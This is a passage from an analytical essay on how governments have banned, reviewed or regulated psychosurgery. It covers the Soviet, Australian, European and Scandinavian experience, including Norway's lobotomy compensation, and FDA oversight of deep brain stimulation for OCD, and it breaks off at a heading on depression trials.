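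The ban did not produce better evidence either. One Soviet follow-up, published in 1960, found no clinical improvement in any of 41 leucotomy patients. The same patients had adapted well and were no longer agitated, but in the study's words, "the effect is achieved by the price of defect". Walter Freeman, who ignored such defects, would have counted many of them as successes. The Soviet study discounted the patients' calm, so neither approach gives a fair account of what they gained and lost. Lichterman believes the study was published to justify the ban.

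Even so, the Soviet order against lobotomy probably did more good than harm in its first years. The reasons for it had little to do with patients' welfare, but it spared them an operation that American surgeons kept performing for several more years.

### How New South Wales came to prohibit psychosurgery

New South Wales was once the centre of Australian psychosurgery. Surgeons in Sydney operated on the amygdala for aggressive behaviour between 1967 and 1977, and the state held an inquiry into psychosurgery. At first the state chose review rather than a ban. Its *Mental Health Act* (1983), which has the same name and year as the British Act, covered psychosurgery in a division of seventeen sections, separate from the division on prohibited treatments.

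The state moved psychosurgery to the prohibited list in 2007. By then a scandal at Chelmsford Hospital in Sydney had damaged trust in psychiatrists. Doctors there had used "deep sleep therapy", in which they kept patients heavily sedated for long periods. Crikey, an Australian news site, says the state's mental health law exists "under the shadow" of Chelmsford, and links the scandal to the ban on psychosurgery. The ban's wording fits that account, because the *Mental Health Act 2007* prohibits deep sleep therapy, insulin coma therapy and psychosurgery in a single list.

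When the minister Paul Lynch introduced the bill, he gave no reason for adding psychosurgery to the list. According to the NSW Legislative Assembly's *Mental Health Bill 2007* (2007), he did say it was crucial that the ban "did not prevent treatment and research into other debilitating medical conditions", so the government would list exempt conditions in regulations.

The Act defines psychosurgery by its purpose. The definition covers making a lesion, by any surgical technique, primarily to alter a person's thoughts, emotions or behaviour. It also covers using electrodes for that purpose, even if they destroy no tissue, so it includes deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The *Mental Health Amendment (Psychosurgery) Regulation 2010* exempted procedures for Parkinson's disease, Tourette syndrome, chronic tic disorder, tremor and dystonia, a disorder of muscle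 contractions. The *Mental Health Regulation 2019* added epilepsy. That regulation was due to lapse on 1 September 2025 unless the government replaced or extended it, so the exemptions may have changed.

These exemptions have odd results. Many people with Tourette syndrome also have obsessive-compulsive disorder. A surgeon in Sydney may implant electrodes to relieve such a patient's tics, but commits an offence if the main purpose is to relieve the obsessions, even though the surgical risk is much the same and the patient is equally able to consent.

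Loo, Trollor and colleagues (2010), in *Mental health legislation and psychiatric treatments in NSW*, argued that the ban did not match the clinical evidence and discriminated against people with psychiatric disorders who might benefit as deep brain stimulation developed. The charge of discrimination is persuasive. The clinical argument was weaker because psychiatric stimulation was still experimental in 2010, but uncertainty about a treatment is normally a reason to regulate trials of it, and the Act prevents trials as well as treatment.

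The NSW government has relaxed the rule for epilepsy, a neurological disease. Its *Application of the Better Regulation Principles* (2020) justifies the exemption in one sentence, saying there was "sufficient evidence" to support surgery. The Act lets regulations exempt any "condition or an illness", neurological or not, so on a plain reading the government could exempt obsessive-compulsive disorder without asking parliament to amend the Act.

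Two other Australian jurisdictions have criminal bans. The details in the table come from Chandler and colleagues, who converted the penalties into Australian dollars at 2019 values.

| Jurisdiction | What is a crime | Does this include electrodes for psychiatric illness? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Lesions or stimulation meant primarily to alter thoughts, emotions or behaviour, except for listed conditions | Yes | About $5,500 |
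| Northern Territory | Psychosurgery on any person | Yes | About $13,345 |
| Queensland | Deliberately damaging or removing brain tissue to treat mental illness | No, a tribunal can approve them | Two years in prison, or about $26,000 |

The Queensland Law Handbook (2025) confirms that psychosurgery was still an offence in Queensland in January 2025. New South Wales has one of the two broadest bans and the smallest fine, $5,500. A neurosurgeon could afford that, but a hospital is unlikely to let its staff commit an offence, so the ban probably has more effect than the fine alone would. Oregon relies on the same kind of pressure, but threatens the surgeon's licence instead of imposing a fine.

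Queensland's rule is easier to defend. It forbids lesions and requires review of the use of electrodes, which doctors can switch off. That distinction makes sense if the main worry is permanent damage.

The New South Wales ban must have stopped very few lesion operations, because they had nearly died out on their own almost two decades earlier. It most affects people who want deep brain stimulation, which hardly existed as a psychiatric treatment when concern about psychosurgery first arose there.

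### Bans on particular patients and purposes

Partial bans are more common. South Africa's *General Regulations* on mental health care prohibit psychosurgery on anyone who cannot give informed consent. For other patients, two independent psychiatrists must report that all previous treatment has failed and that the operation is necessary, and the provincial head of health must approve it. Ontario also excludes people who cannot consent, and violations carry a fine of up to C$25,000. Newfoundland and Labrador excludes involuntary patients, which is close to the rule the Detroit judges set in *Kaimowitz*. New Zealand excludes anyone under 17, even if they have the capacity to consent.

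Canada's Criminal Code has a narrower exclusion. A court may order treatment to make an accused person fit to stand trial, but it may not order psychosurgery. This stops the state from surgically altering a defendant's brain so that a prosecution can proceed, but it does not restrict what the same person may choose as a patient.

Some governments instead limit the diagnoses for which psychosurgery is allowed. Chile allows it only for severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder that has resisted treatment, and a national commission must check each case. Its decree justifies these limits by the lack of scientific evidence and consensus about the benefits. Unlike a ban based on a scandal, this justification gives Chile a reason to add a diagnosis when the evidence improves.

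In Utah it is a crime to give anyone psychiatric treatment, including "lobotomy or surgery", in order to change "his concept of, belief about, or faith in God". None of the other laws that Chandler and colleagues review protects a particular belief by name. On a plain reading, the Utah law applies even if the patient asks for the change. But it covers only treatment given for that purpose, so a surgeon who operated for depression would not break it if the patient then stopped caring about religion, even if the surgeon knew this might happen.

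### Ireland, Portugal and a board that doctors set up

Chandler and colleagues examined psychosurgery laws from Britain, Ireland and Portugal, and none is a national ban. They did not search every European country, so a ban may exist elsewhere, but the claim that "many countries" forbade psychosurgery needs statutes to support it.

Ireland's Mental Health Act of 2001, as it stood when Chandler and colleagues reviewed it in 2021, required the patient's written consent and a tribunal's approval for operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning. A court could hear appeals from the tribunal. For a child admitted involuntarily, a court had to approve the operation. The Act's definition of mental disorder clearly included intellectual disability but probably not addiction, so surgery for aggression in a person with an intellectual disability needed approval, while surgery for heroin addiction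 probably did not.

In 2008 Green Party members of the Irish parliament's upper house tried to change this law with a bill on psychosurgery and electroconvulsive therapy. Speaking for the bill, one of them said that the medical model behind both treatments was "increasingly being challenged" (Oireachtas, 2008). By December 2009 the sponsors had decided to concentrate on electroconvulsive therapy without consent. They deleted the section on psychosurgery, although they still wanted a later review to deal with psychosurgery (*Mental Health (Involuntary Procedures) (Amendment) Bill 2008*, 2009).

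Portugal, where Moniz invented the leucotomy, also restricted psychosurgery. Its 1998 mental health law required two psychiatrists appointed by the National Council of Mental Health to give a favourable written opinion on a "psychosurgical intervention". The law did not define that term, so it was unclear whether electrodes counted. Portugal passed a new mental health law in 2023, so the 1998 rule is a guide to how the country first dealt with the problem rather than to current requirements for surgeons.

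In the Netherlands, psychiatrists and neurosurgeons set up their own review board in the 1970s, which later considered Belgian cases too. The Dutch Health Council called it a "good example of self-regulation". In Belgium, a committee with members from the four Flemish universities checks whether the operation is appropriate and whether the patient can consent. Its opinions were at first only advisory, but Chandler and colleagues report that its approval now seems to be legally required in at least some situations. The Belgian decree they cite concerns what public health insurance pays for implants. If approval is a condition of payment, the committee has power over access to an expensive treatment even though unapproved surgery is not a crime.

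American officials hoped for this arrangement in 1978, when they left psychosurgery to a voluntary Joint Committee that had no visible effect. The Dutch and Belgian doctors created their board themselves, and each country had few surgeons to persuade, which may explain why the board survived. It did not keep new methods out, since González and colleagues credit a Belgian group with the first report of deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in 1999. But a board of colleagues may share the surgeons' enthusiasm, and neither surgeons nor patients would necessarily notice.

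### Who has crossed a border?

The best evidence that patients travel comes from Australia. In its 2011–12 report, which Chandler and colleagues quote, Victoria's Psychosurgery Review Board counted five applications since 2007 for patients from other states. The board attributed these applications to restrictions or bans on deep brain stimulation elsewhere, and noted that New South Wales was examining its ban.

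Only some of this movement is due to bans. One applicant in 2011–12 and another in 2024–25 came from South Australia, which allows the surgery, and may have travelled because Melbourne had an experienced team. Patients travel for that reason even where there is no ban, such as the patient in Ireland whom English certifiers visited in the 1990s. The patient from New South Wales in 2024–25 is a clearer example of movement caused by a ban, since no hospital in that state could lawfully have offered the treatment.

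Three Victorians applied for the treatment in 2024–25. New South Wales has about a fifth more people, so if its residents wanted the treatment as often, three or four would have applied, but only one did so in Melbourne. These figures are far too small to rely on, but they are consistent with the state's ban denying treatment to a few people each year, probably those with less money or less family support.

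Patients who travel for the operation may also have trouble getting follow-up care at home. Doctors have to adjust the stimulation repeatedly, and the New South Wales Act prohibits the "use" of electrodes to influence thoughts or emotions by stimulation, as well as their implantation. Under a literal reading, a psychiatrist in Sydney could commit an offence by adjusting a device that surgeons had lawfully implanted in Melbourne. A court might well read the section more narrowly, but a cautious doctor could still refuse, and the patient would then have to keep travelling for care.

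There is much less evidence that surgeons or trials have relocated. Chandler and colleagues warn that research, particularly on aggression in people with intellectual disabilities, could move to countries with weaker oversight, but they do not identify a surgeon or trial that moved because of a ban. They also think patients are unlikely to travel abroad in large numbers for now because the treatments are expensive and mostly experimental, although some clinics advertise psychiatric brain surgery to foreigners.

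It is hard to tell whether patients or surgeons have moved to permissive places, because surgery can be concentrated there without anyone having moved. According to NEURON, Roberto Martínez-Álvarez's team in Spain performed ablative surgery or radiosurgery on 120 psychiatric patients over about ten years, 45 of them for aggression related to conditions such as autism and schizophrenia. If their disabilities prevented them from consenting, few of those 45 could have had the same treatment in a place that requires the patient's own consent. But nothing suggests that the team or its patients went to Spain to avoid another country's law.

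The same is true of surgery for addiction. Around 2000, surgeons in St Petersburg and China destroyed small areas of the brain to treat heroin addiction. They were local surgeons, so their work is evidence of what doctors will try where rules are weak, not evidence that foreign bans drove surgeons to move.

China's health ministry tightened its rules in 2008, restricting psychosurgery to approved institutions and to severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, depression or anxiety that had resisted treatment. The rules expressly exclude schizophrenia, and they also exclude addiction by leaving it off the permitted list. A medical ethics committee must approve each case, and provincial officials must inspect the work and send the ministry a summary. One criterion for choosing patients is abnormal brain tissue or "frequent abnormal brainwave activity". The Detroit researchers set a similar criterion,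 and it is no better as a safeguard in China unless someone has shown that patients who meet it benefit more. It is unclear how strictly officials have enforced the rules.

### Is a total ban justified?

Supporters of a ban can argue that review fails in the most important cases. Reviewers can accept an invalid consent, as the Detroit committees did, and a patient whom surgery has made indifferent may never complain. If reviewers make a mistake, surgeons cannot restore the destroyed tissue. A ban is also easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out whether the operation took place, not whether the patient validly consented.

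Opponents of a ban answer that it harms people who have no other treatment left to try. NEURON's project found preliminary evidence that both deep brain stimulation and capsulotomy help some people with intractable obsessive-compulsive disorder at an acceptable risk, though it also called for randomized trials. A ban prevents those trials, so evidence that might justify lifting it has to come from elsewhere. A ban also leads some patients to seek surgery in other jurisdictions, where the legislature that passed it cannot protect them.

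Permanence is not always a reason to refuse a competent adult, either. Some Belgian patients interviewed after treatment had chosen stimulation because doctors could reverse it, and others had chosen capsulotomy because it was a "quick fix". People who do not want to maintain a device for the rest of their lives may reasonably prefer a lesion.

The claim that nobody can police abuse fits the lobotomy era and Detroit better than later practice. Where the law has required reviewers whom the surgeon did not choose, as in England and Victoria, the published records contain no comparable case. This is limited reassurance, because those reviewers rarely refuse permission and abuse could go unrecorded. But there are now so few operations that a regulator could closely examine each one before and after surgery, which would have been impossible with thousands of lobotomies a year.

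A ban also stops only one method of abuse. Soviet psychiatrists later confined political dissidents and forced drugs on them while the order against leucotomy was still in force. Frank Ervin had predicted that a government wanting to control people would choose drugs.

The evidence therefore supports a ban in circumstances like those of 1950, when a damaging operation was common, no good trials existed and nobody independent was checking, but not a total ban today on operations that competent adults choose and independent reviewers approve. The case for prohibiting ablative surgery on people who cannot consent, as England does, is much stronger.

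The New South Wales ban is the hardest to justify because it covers electrodes that doctors can switch off. Parliament would do better to copy Queensland and let a tribunal approve stimulation for patients who consent than to add obsessive-compulsive disorder to the list of exempt conditions. The Act does not count an exempt procedure as psychosurgery, so surgeons who could now be prosecuted for the treatment could then perform it without special approval.

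## Lobotomy inquiries and compensation in Scandinavia

Bans and review boards protect future patients but do not help people who have already had the surgery. In 1996 Norway's parliament, the Storting, voted to pay every surviving lobotomy patient NOK 100,000, then roughly US$15,000. A year later, Sweden's parliament rejected a similar payment by 276 votes to 30.

### How many people, and who they were

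Joar Tranøy, a psychologist and criminologist in Oslo, calculated in *Lobotomy in Scandinavian Psychiatry* (1996) that Scandinavian hospitals lobotomized 2.5 times as many people per capita as American hospitals. Denmark probably had the highest rate in the world. *Book announcement history of Danish lobotomy* (H-Madness, 2010), a notice of a book by the historian Jesper Vaczy Kragh, reports more than 4,000 operations there between 1939 and 1956. Medical Museion's *PhD defence Jesper V Kragh on Danish psychosurgery 1922-1983* puts the total at about 4,500 by 1983.

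Norway's official inquiry estimated that 2,500 operations took place in Norway between 1941 and 1974, though Torkildsen's *Lessons to be learnt from the history of lobotomy* gives about 3,000 for 1940 to 1960 alone. The Swedish figure is the least certain. The Norwegian inquiry estimated about 1,500 operations in Sweden, but Deseret News' *4,500 lobotomized in Sweden in 1944-63* describes a 1998 Swedish television investigation that found three times as many.

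The rates in the table use each country's population in about 1950.

| Country | Estimated operations | Per 100,000 people | Recorded deaths after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 4,000 to 4,500 | 93 to 105 | 7.6% |
| Norway | 2,500 to 3,000 | 76 to 91 | About 10% in the records the inquiry examined |
| Sweden | 1,500 to 4,500 | 21 to 64 | 7.4% at one state hospital, and at first over 15% in some city hospitals |
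| England and Wales | Over 10,000 | About 23 | About 2% |
| United States | 20,000 to 40,000 | 13 to 26 | – |

Tranøy's ratio of 2.5 is consistent with the higher American estimate. The lower estimate, which H-Madness uses, implies that Scandinavian hospitals operated at least four times as often as American ones.

The death rates are alarming even if hospitals counted deaths over different periods. Kenneth Ögren's thesis, *Psychosurgery in Sweden 1944–1958*, suggests one possible reason. Neurosurgeons in Stockholm performed the first Swedish operations in 1944, but general surgeons operated when two state mental hospitals began large-scale lobotomy in 1946 and 1947, and this became normal across the country.

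Most of the patients had severe psychiatric illness, and many had been in hospital for years. At Umedalen, one of those two Swedish hospitals, 84% of the 771 people lobotomised between 1947 and 1958 were diagnosed with schizophrenia, and nearly two-thirds were women. But Danish doctors also operated on at least 300 people with intellectual disabilities between 1947 and 1983, some as young as six. Kragh said in Medical Xpress' *Mentally handicapped Danes lobotomised* (2010) that the doctors did not expect to cure these patients completely and "wanted to pacify them". The Swedish television investigation found that some patients were as young as seven and that doctors performed many operations without relatives' permission.

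Historians disagree about why lobotomy was so common. The Norwegian inquiry pointed to a shortage of hospital places, but Tranøy found that the most crowded and understaffed hospitals did not operate most often. Both may be right, since crowding could explain why doctors wanted the operation but not why some hospitals used it much more than others. In the Swedish Research Council's *Swedish Big Brother behind lobotomies in the 1940s and 1950s* (2007), Ögren suggests that Swedish doctors were more used to deciding for patients than American doctors were.

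### The campaign in Norway

Tranøy had permission to read lobotomy patients' records for a doctoral thesis, and he circulated a paper about the high death rate at Gaustad, a mental hospital in Oslo. In his account, *Sprengningen av de lukkede rom* (2004, "Blowing open the closed rooms"), the thesis soon came to a halt, and the University of Oslo's governing body ordered an investigation of the paper after the university's psychiatrists pressed for one. This is Tranøy's side of the dispute, but the inquiry later confirmed that Oslo's death rate was high.

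Survivors formed a support group led by Mary Lehne. The politician Erling Folkvord took up their cause, and the newspaper *Dagbladet* publicized it. In March 1991 *Dagbladet* reported that the CIA had paid for Norwegian brain research. Later research found that the related accusations against the brain researcher Carl Wilhelm Sem-Jacobsen had little support and were in all probability false. The case for compensating lobotomy patients was based on hospital records, not on these accusations.

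Some of the most damaging evidence came from the doctors' own publications. *Hofmo og Gaustad og legen som gikk imot lobotomi* (2004), an article in the Norwegian psychologists' journal, quotes Professor Ødegaard, a leading Nordic psychiatrist, who wrote in 1948 that most patients became "more ethically passive" but were cheerful and compliant, and so still pleasant company. He had noticed a change in what his patients cared about and judged it partly by how agreeable it made them to others.

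### What the inquiry found

The Norwegian government's inquiry published its report, *Utredning om lobotomi* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 1992), after its investigators examined a sample of 319 patient records. *Lobotomy at the Gaustad hospital* (Ersland, Kringlen and colleagues, 1993) describes the records of 300 lobotomy patients and 19 patients who had stereotactic surgery there. These also total 319, so the two samples are probably the same. If so, the findings describe one hospital with about 500 lobotomy patients, not Norway as a whole.

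About half of the patients in the sample were unchanged after surgery, 35% had improved, 5% were worse and 10% had died. Deaths are much harder to misjudge than improvement. The 35% figure is weak evidence of benefit for the same reasons as Freeman's figures, and a doctor who thought like Ødegaard could record docility as improvement.

Defenders of lobotomy could cite an early controlled study in which 58% of patients improved after the operation, compared with 3% of similar patients who did not have it. This is consistent with the Canadian finding that surgery did not make patients more likely to be discharged, because a patient who became calmer on the ward could count as improved without going home.

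The investigators also judged each operation by the ethical standards of its time, and found 64% acceptable, 28% doubtful and 9% (27 cases) clearly unethical. Their objections included weak medical grounds for operating, pressure on people to consent, false information about the effects, and the use of force. They found unacceptable consent practices or operations against the will of the patient or relatives in about 5% of cases. The true share was probably higher, because doctors had little reason to record that they had bullied a patient into agreeing.

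The inquiry did not condemn the doctors' ethical awareness as a whole, citing a "desperate lack" of effective alternatives. Its main criticism was that surgeons performed more and more operations despite the deaths, and neither hospital heads nor the health authorities intervened. Norway continued using lobotomy longer than its neighbours, partly because its academic psychiatry was weak and slow to adopt chlorpromazine.

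### The payments

According to Wittich's *Wir meinen es doch gut* (1998), a commission found that the Norwegian state had no legal duty to compensate the patients. The Storting decided on 18 June 1996 to pay them anyway. The payment was *ex gratia*, made without admitting liability, and implied no official view on whether lobotomy had been a good or bad treatment.

Every surviving lobotomy patient was eligible for the same NOK 100,000. Applicants did not have to prove that the operation had harmed them, that they had refused it or that a doctor had made a mistake.

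According to the Norwegian Board of Health's annual report, *Årsrapport 1996* (Statens helsetilsyn, 1997), the Board opened the compensation scheme in August 1996 for one year and publicized it in newspapers and directly to psychiatric institutions. By the end of December it had received 432 applications and paid 282 people a total of NOK 28.1 million. The other 150 applicants may have been waiting for a decision or been refused. Parliament had set aside NOK 50 million, enough for 500 people.

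According to reports in October 1997, the Board had paid about 430 people, almost as many as the 432 who had applied in the first five months. The two figures are so close that somebody may have mistaken applications for payments.

One man's case shows how much the simple rules mattered. Born in 1950, he had a lobotomy after doctors failed to stop involuntary jerking in his arms and legs. He received the NOK 100,000, then applied for more under Norway's ordinary *ex gratia* scheme, which assesses each claim individually. Justis- og politidepartementet's *Billighetserstatninger av statskassen* (2000), a justice ministry paper, records that the Board found nothing to criticize in the decision to operate, and the committee in charge refused his claim. He appealed, saying that his months on a special ward had felt like one long experiment and that a psychiatric patient had no protection against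 it, but the Board replied that this was not new medical information.

If the Storting had sent lobotomy patients through the ordinary scheme, he would apparently have received nothing. In the period the ministry paper covers, the committee granted 180 of 481 claims, or 37%, with an average award of about NOK 77,000. Individual assessment also takes a lot of work. According to a Storting committee report, there were 220 appeals in the 1997–98 session alone.

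### Sweden's refusal

Norway's decision led Swedish politicians and doctors to ask whether Sweden should do the same. Per Mindus, a psychiatrist at Stockholm's Karolinska Hospital, wrote in 1997 that Sweden's history made the question harder. Swedish doctors had adopted chlorpromazine early, were thought to have been more aware of lobotomy's risks, and had probably performed fewer lobotomies per capita.

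The last of these points depended on the low estimate of 1,500 operations. If the television investigation was right, Sweden's rate was close to Norway's. The point about awareness can also count against Sweden, because doctors who knew the risks had less excuse for operating on patients who had not agreed. Gösta Rylander and Torsten Bingley warned about personality changes in patients in 1947, when Umedalen was just beginning to operate on hundreds of people.

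Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare and its social affairs minister both opposed compensation. In October 1997 parliament debated a Christian Democrat motion to pay lobotomy patients a general sum, as Norway had done. The committee majority said doctors had followed the science and accepted practice of their day. The motion's supporters answered that critics had called lobotomy an abuse from the beginning, so its patients deserved the same treatment as people sterilized by force, whose claims the government had agreed to investigate. Opponents replied that the state had forced people to be sterilized, whereas doctors had performed lobotomies for the patient's own good.

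That distinction is real for many patients, but it could not justify refusing everyone, because it does not fit people whom doctors operated on by force or children whose relatives never agreed. The television investigation that reported such cases came out the year after the vote. Sweden appears not to have set up a general payment for lobotomy patients since then.

### Denmark's later discovery

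Some former lobotomy patients in Denmark received compensation, but it is uncertain how many did, how much they got, or whether there was ever a general scheme.

Few people knew about the operations on disabled people, according to BioEdge's *Dark past of Danish disabled*, until Kragh described them in 2010. Denmark had outlawed lobotomy in 1983, according to Medical Xpress, but a child who had the operation at six in 1947 would have been 69 in 2010 and 85 in 2026. Some of these patients may therefore still be alive and could benefit from a Danish compensation scheme.

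### Who misses out when redress is late

Norway's 432 applicants in 1996 were about 17% of the estimated 2,500 people who had the operation. Many of the others had died. The scheme paid only survivors, so it gave nothing for the people the operation had killed. If the death rate in the inquiry's sample applied to the whole country, the operation killed about 250 people. The true number may be lower, because deaths were unusually common in Oslo.

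Paying the families would have recognized those deaths, but deciding which relatives to pay would have been difficult, because some had pressed for the operation or agreed to it, while others had opposed it or never been asked. A scheme could have paid for a memorial, or paid only relatives who had not consented, though many hospital records would not have shown who had agreed.

Poor records also affect survivors. Estimates for Norway differ by 500 operations, and those for Sweden by 3,000, so neither country can have had a complete list of its patients. The Norwegian Board placed notices in newspapers, which also suggests that it could not write to every patient. A person whose hospital had closed or lost its files might have struggled to prove that the operation took place, even though Norway required no proof of harm. In doubtful cases, a scan showing surgical damage or a statement from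 a former nurse could reasonably replace a missing file.

Lobotomy also left some people less able to claim. A person who has lost initiative may not read a notice, fill in a form or see why claiming matters. The notices to institutions reached staff who could help, but would not have reached someone living alone. The Board planned more publicity for the spring of 1997, which probably brought in some of these people, but the one-year limit was still hard to justify. Patients had waited more than twenty years for the state to act, and the operation may have delayed their claims, so the scheme should have stayed open for as long as any of them were alive.

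The hardest problem is to separate the harm done by surgery from the effects of the illness. A Swedish doctor who had worked in a large mental hospital before chlorpromazine remembered that lobotomy patients later responded worse to drugs and rehabilitation. Many lacked the motivation to live outside hospital, although their psychotic behaviour had improved dramatically. He thought it extremely difficult to weigh one effect against the other. Apathy is also a common symptom of schizophrenia, so even a careful examiner might not be able to tell how much of it the surgery caused.

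In 1968, two Swedish professors described a clearer case, a woman with severe anxiety and suicidal thoughts who had undergone a lobotomy two years earlier. Afterwards she was almost free of anxiety without medication, but she had become sluggish, gained 13 kilograms, lost all sexual desire and stopped caring what other people thought. She said she was satisfied, and the professors considered her personality changes a reasonable trade-off. Her satisfaction, like other patients' approval after surgery, does not show that she would have accepted that trade-off beforehand.

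A proposal in the Swedish debate of 1997 would have required officials to make such comparisons. It called for insurance that would compensate people harmed by treatments doctors had since abandoned, without blaming any individual doctor. It would have covered patients who had died or been left much worse off, and those whose doctors had operated on weak grounds or with poor technique. It would have excluded people whom lobotomy had helped to survive and live somewhat better. Sweden already had no-fault insurance for medical injuries, but claims lapsed after ten years, too soon for lobotomy patients.

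The exclusion would have required someone to decide decades later which patients the operation had helped, often from notes by the doctors who had ordered it. Norway's flat payment avoided this, though it went to some people who may have benefited and gave the worst injured no more than anyone else. Those faults were acceptable because there were only a few hundred elderly claimants, and the flat payment spared them an argument about whether their damage was real. A second, larger payment for people who could show serious injury would have been fairer still, as long as losing that claim did not affect the first payment.

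### The standards of the time

The best defence of the doctors is that they faced wards full of severely ill people and had almost no treatment to offer. The Swedish doctor who remembered the patients' lack of motivation also called the wards before chlorpromazine a hell for patients, staff and relatives, and thought his colleagues had been right to try surgery. A provincial psychiatrist who trusted the experts after Moniz's Nobel Prize was not obviously negligent, and it would be unfair to condemn him for not knowing about drugs that nobody had discovered.

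Tranøy replies that ignorance is no excuse, because doctors discussed the damage very early. Some doctors also acted on this knowledge. Wittich reports that the head of neurosurgery at Ullevål, another Oslo hospital, refused to perform the operation. Standards therefore varied at the time, and doctors who chose lobotomy did so while others in the profession opposed it.

The doctors also did not always meet the standards that their defenders cite. The Norwegian investigators applied the ethics of the period and still found 27 clear failures, even though they were doctors judging earlier members of their own profession. Hospitals could count their deaths in the 1940s, so recognising the danger did not require the ethics of the 1990s. Some Scandinavian hospitals were losing patients at four or five times the English rate. The defence also weakens with each year after chlorpromazine became available,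 and Norwegian surgeons were still operating in 1974.

The Swedish majority was wrong to decide compensation on the basis of what doctors knew at the time. That is a sound rule for assigning blame, but a patient who lost her initiative to an operation that the state's hospitals recommended is just as injured even if her doctor meant well.

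## Deep brain stimulation as a regulated device

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) appealed to psychiatrists partly because doctors can switch it off, whereas nobody could undo the Scandinavian lobotomies. The surgeon connects electrodes in the brain to a generator under the skin, and doctors then adjust the current to suit the patient. González and colleagues trace the method to 1987, when surgeons first relieved a Parkinson's tremor by stimulating the thalamus. The current seemed to act much like a lesion but left the tissue in place. The Belgian group that first used DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) stimulated the fibres that surgeons destroy in a capsulotomy.

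In the United States, deep brain stimulation brought psychiatric brain surgery under medical device law. Officials had said in 1978 that the government could judge the safety and effectiveness of drugs and devices but had no procedure for doing the same with surgery. A brain stimulator is a device, so a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell one.

### What the FDA approves

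The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated use, such as treating tremor. A high-risk implant normally needs premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective for that use. The agency looks at results from groups of patients and does not decide whether a particular patient should have the implant or has validly consented to it. Doctors may use an approved device for a purpose the FDA has never assessed.

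The National Commission wanted outside review of every patient, including those receiving electrodes, but its scheme never took effect. A patient's implant therefore needs outside approval only if state law requires it, as California's appears to. Texas's definition of psychosurgery, which Chandler and colleagues quote, covers operations that sever nerve fibres or destroy tissue, so it seems to exclude electrodes.

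### The 2009 exemption for OCD

The FDA first approved DBS for a psychiatric condition through a humanitarian device exemption rather than premarket approval. FDAnews' *Medtronic's Activa DBS Receives HUD Designation for OCD* (2005) reports that the agency designated Medtronic's system a "humanitarian use device" for treatment-resistant OCD, as an alternative to capsulotomy. The FDA granted the exemption in February 2009. According to the medical news site MDedge, the evidence came from 26 patients, whose symptoms had fallen by an average of 40% after a year.

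Congress created the humanitarian device exemption in 1990 to encourage companies to develop devices for rare conditions. The rules appear in the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE) Program* (2019). In 2009 the condition had to affect fewer than 4,000 people a year in the United States, and Congress later raised the limit to 8,000. A device qualifies only if no comparable device is available through ordinary approval. It must not expose patients to an unreasonable or significant risk, and its "probable benefit" to health must outweigh the risk of injury, taking other treatments into account. The company does not have to prove that the device works, but it must state on the label that "the effectiveness of this device for this use has not been demonstrated".

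An institutional review board (IRB) or, since 2017, another suitable local committee must approve use of the device at each hospital. The committee can set conditions, such as requiring that other treatments have failed, but it can also approve the device once and leave the choice of patients to the doctors. The National Commission had given IRBs a much larger job, which included checking each patient's consent.

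Federal device law does not require informed consent when doctors use such a device in routine care, though ordinary medical law still does. A hospital's committee may require doctors to give patients written information. Patients in a trial of the same device have stronger federal protection, because an IRB must approve the trial and the researchers must obtain informed consent, even though patients treated outside the trial may be taking just as large a risk on the same evidence.

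### Did the exemption bypass proper trials?

In February 2011 Joseph Fins, an ethicist at Weill Cornell Medical College, and eight co-authors argued in the journal *Health Affairs* that the FDA had misused the exemption. The co-authors included Bart Nuttin, who had led the Belgian group, and Helen Mayberg, a pioneer of DBS for depression, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the treatment. Their main argument, according to Tate in *If the FDA is wrong, what is the IRB supposed to do?*, was that about half a million Americans had treatment-resistant OCD, far above the limit of 4,000 and enough for the trials that premarket approval requires. Fins also said in a trade newsletter article, FDAnews' *Study Questions Exemption for DBS, FDA Protests* (2011), that the exemption made it unclear whether patients were receiving research or therapy.

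The FDA rejected the criticism, as FDAnews reported in *FDA Calls Study Criticizing HDE Biased, Riddled With Omissions* (2011). Medtronic had already said it expected DBS to suit only a small subset of patients, fewer than 4,000 a year, according to HCPLive's *FDA Approves First DBS Device for OCD*. If half a million people had the condition, that would be fewer than one in 125 of them each year.

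Benjamin Greenberg, who was running a federally funded trial of DBS for OCD, also defended the exemption. According to Neurotech Reports' *Obsessing About DBS*, he argued that only about 15 Americans had received the treatment in each of the previous two years, despite his extensive efforts to reach doctors. He added that the complications were much like those in the tens of thousands of people who had DBS for Parkinson's disease, and that his patients understood the risks very well.

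The legal limit applies to how many people have a condition, not how many receive the device, so Greenberg's figure does not resolve the legal objection. If a company could count only the patients it expected to treat, it could bring even a common illness under the limit. But his figure suggests that full trials would have been harder to run than the critics implied. At 15 patients a year, enrolling 100 people in a trial would take nearly seven years.

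Experience with deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is good evidence about the dangers of the surgery. It is weaker evidence about the effects of stimulating a different region to change someone's anxieties and motives, and it provides no evidence about whether doing so relieves OCD.

Tate described a dilemma for hospitals' institutional review boards (IRBs). An IRB that refused the device because it doubted the exemption would deny patients at that hospital access to it, but approval would let doctors offer a treatment that nobody had properly tested. Some of these patients may have been able to get the treatment through a trial, because Greenberg was recruiting for his at the time, although Tate believed that none was open to them.

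The exemption did not lead to careless mass use. Pinckard-Dover, Ward and Foote (2021), in *The Decline of Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, found that use had fallen since 2009 and that even busy referral centres rarely performed the operation. Insurers commonly refuse to pay, and *Restriction of Access to Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory OCD* argues that these refusals breach the federal law requiring equal coverage of mental and physical illness. A label stating that effectiveness has not been demonstrated gives insurers an easy reason to refuse. As a result, the outside party most likely to decide whether an American patient gets an implant is an insurance company, which has no duty to check whether the patient's consent is valid.

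But the critics were right about the evidence. In 2026, 17 years after the exemption, Medtronic was still describing the system as a humanitarian device of undemonstrated effectiveness. It did start a follow-up study, listed in the trial registry Veeva, to monitor safety and performance, but monitoring cannot replace a controlled trial. *Deep brain stimulation for refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, by a task force of the World Society for Stereotactic and Functional Neurosurgery, still classed the treatment as "emerging" and not established. The FDA was reasonable to give a few desperate patients access to the device, but it would have been better to limit that access to a fixed period and make renewal depend on a trial.

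### Trials for depression

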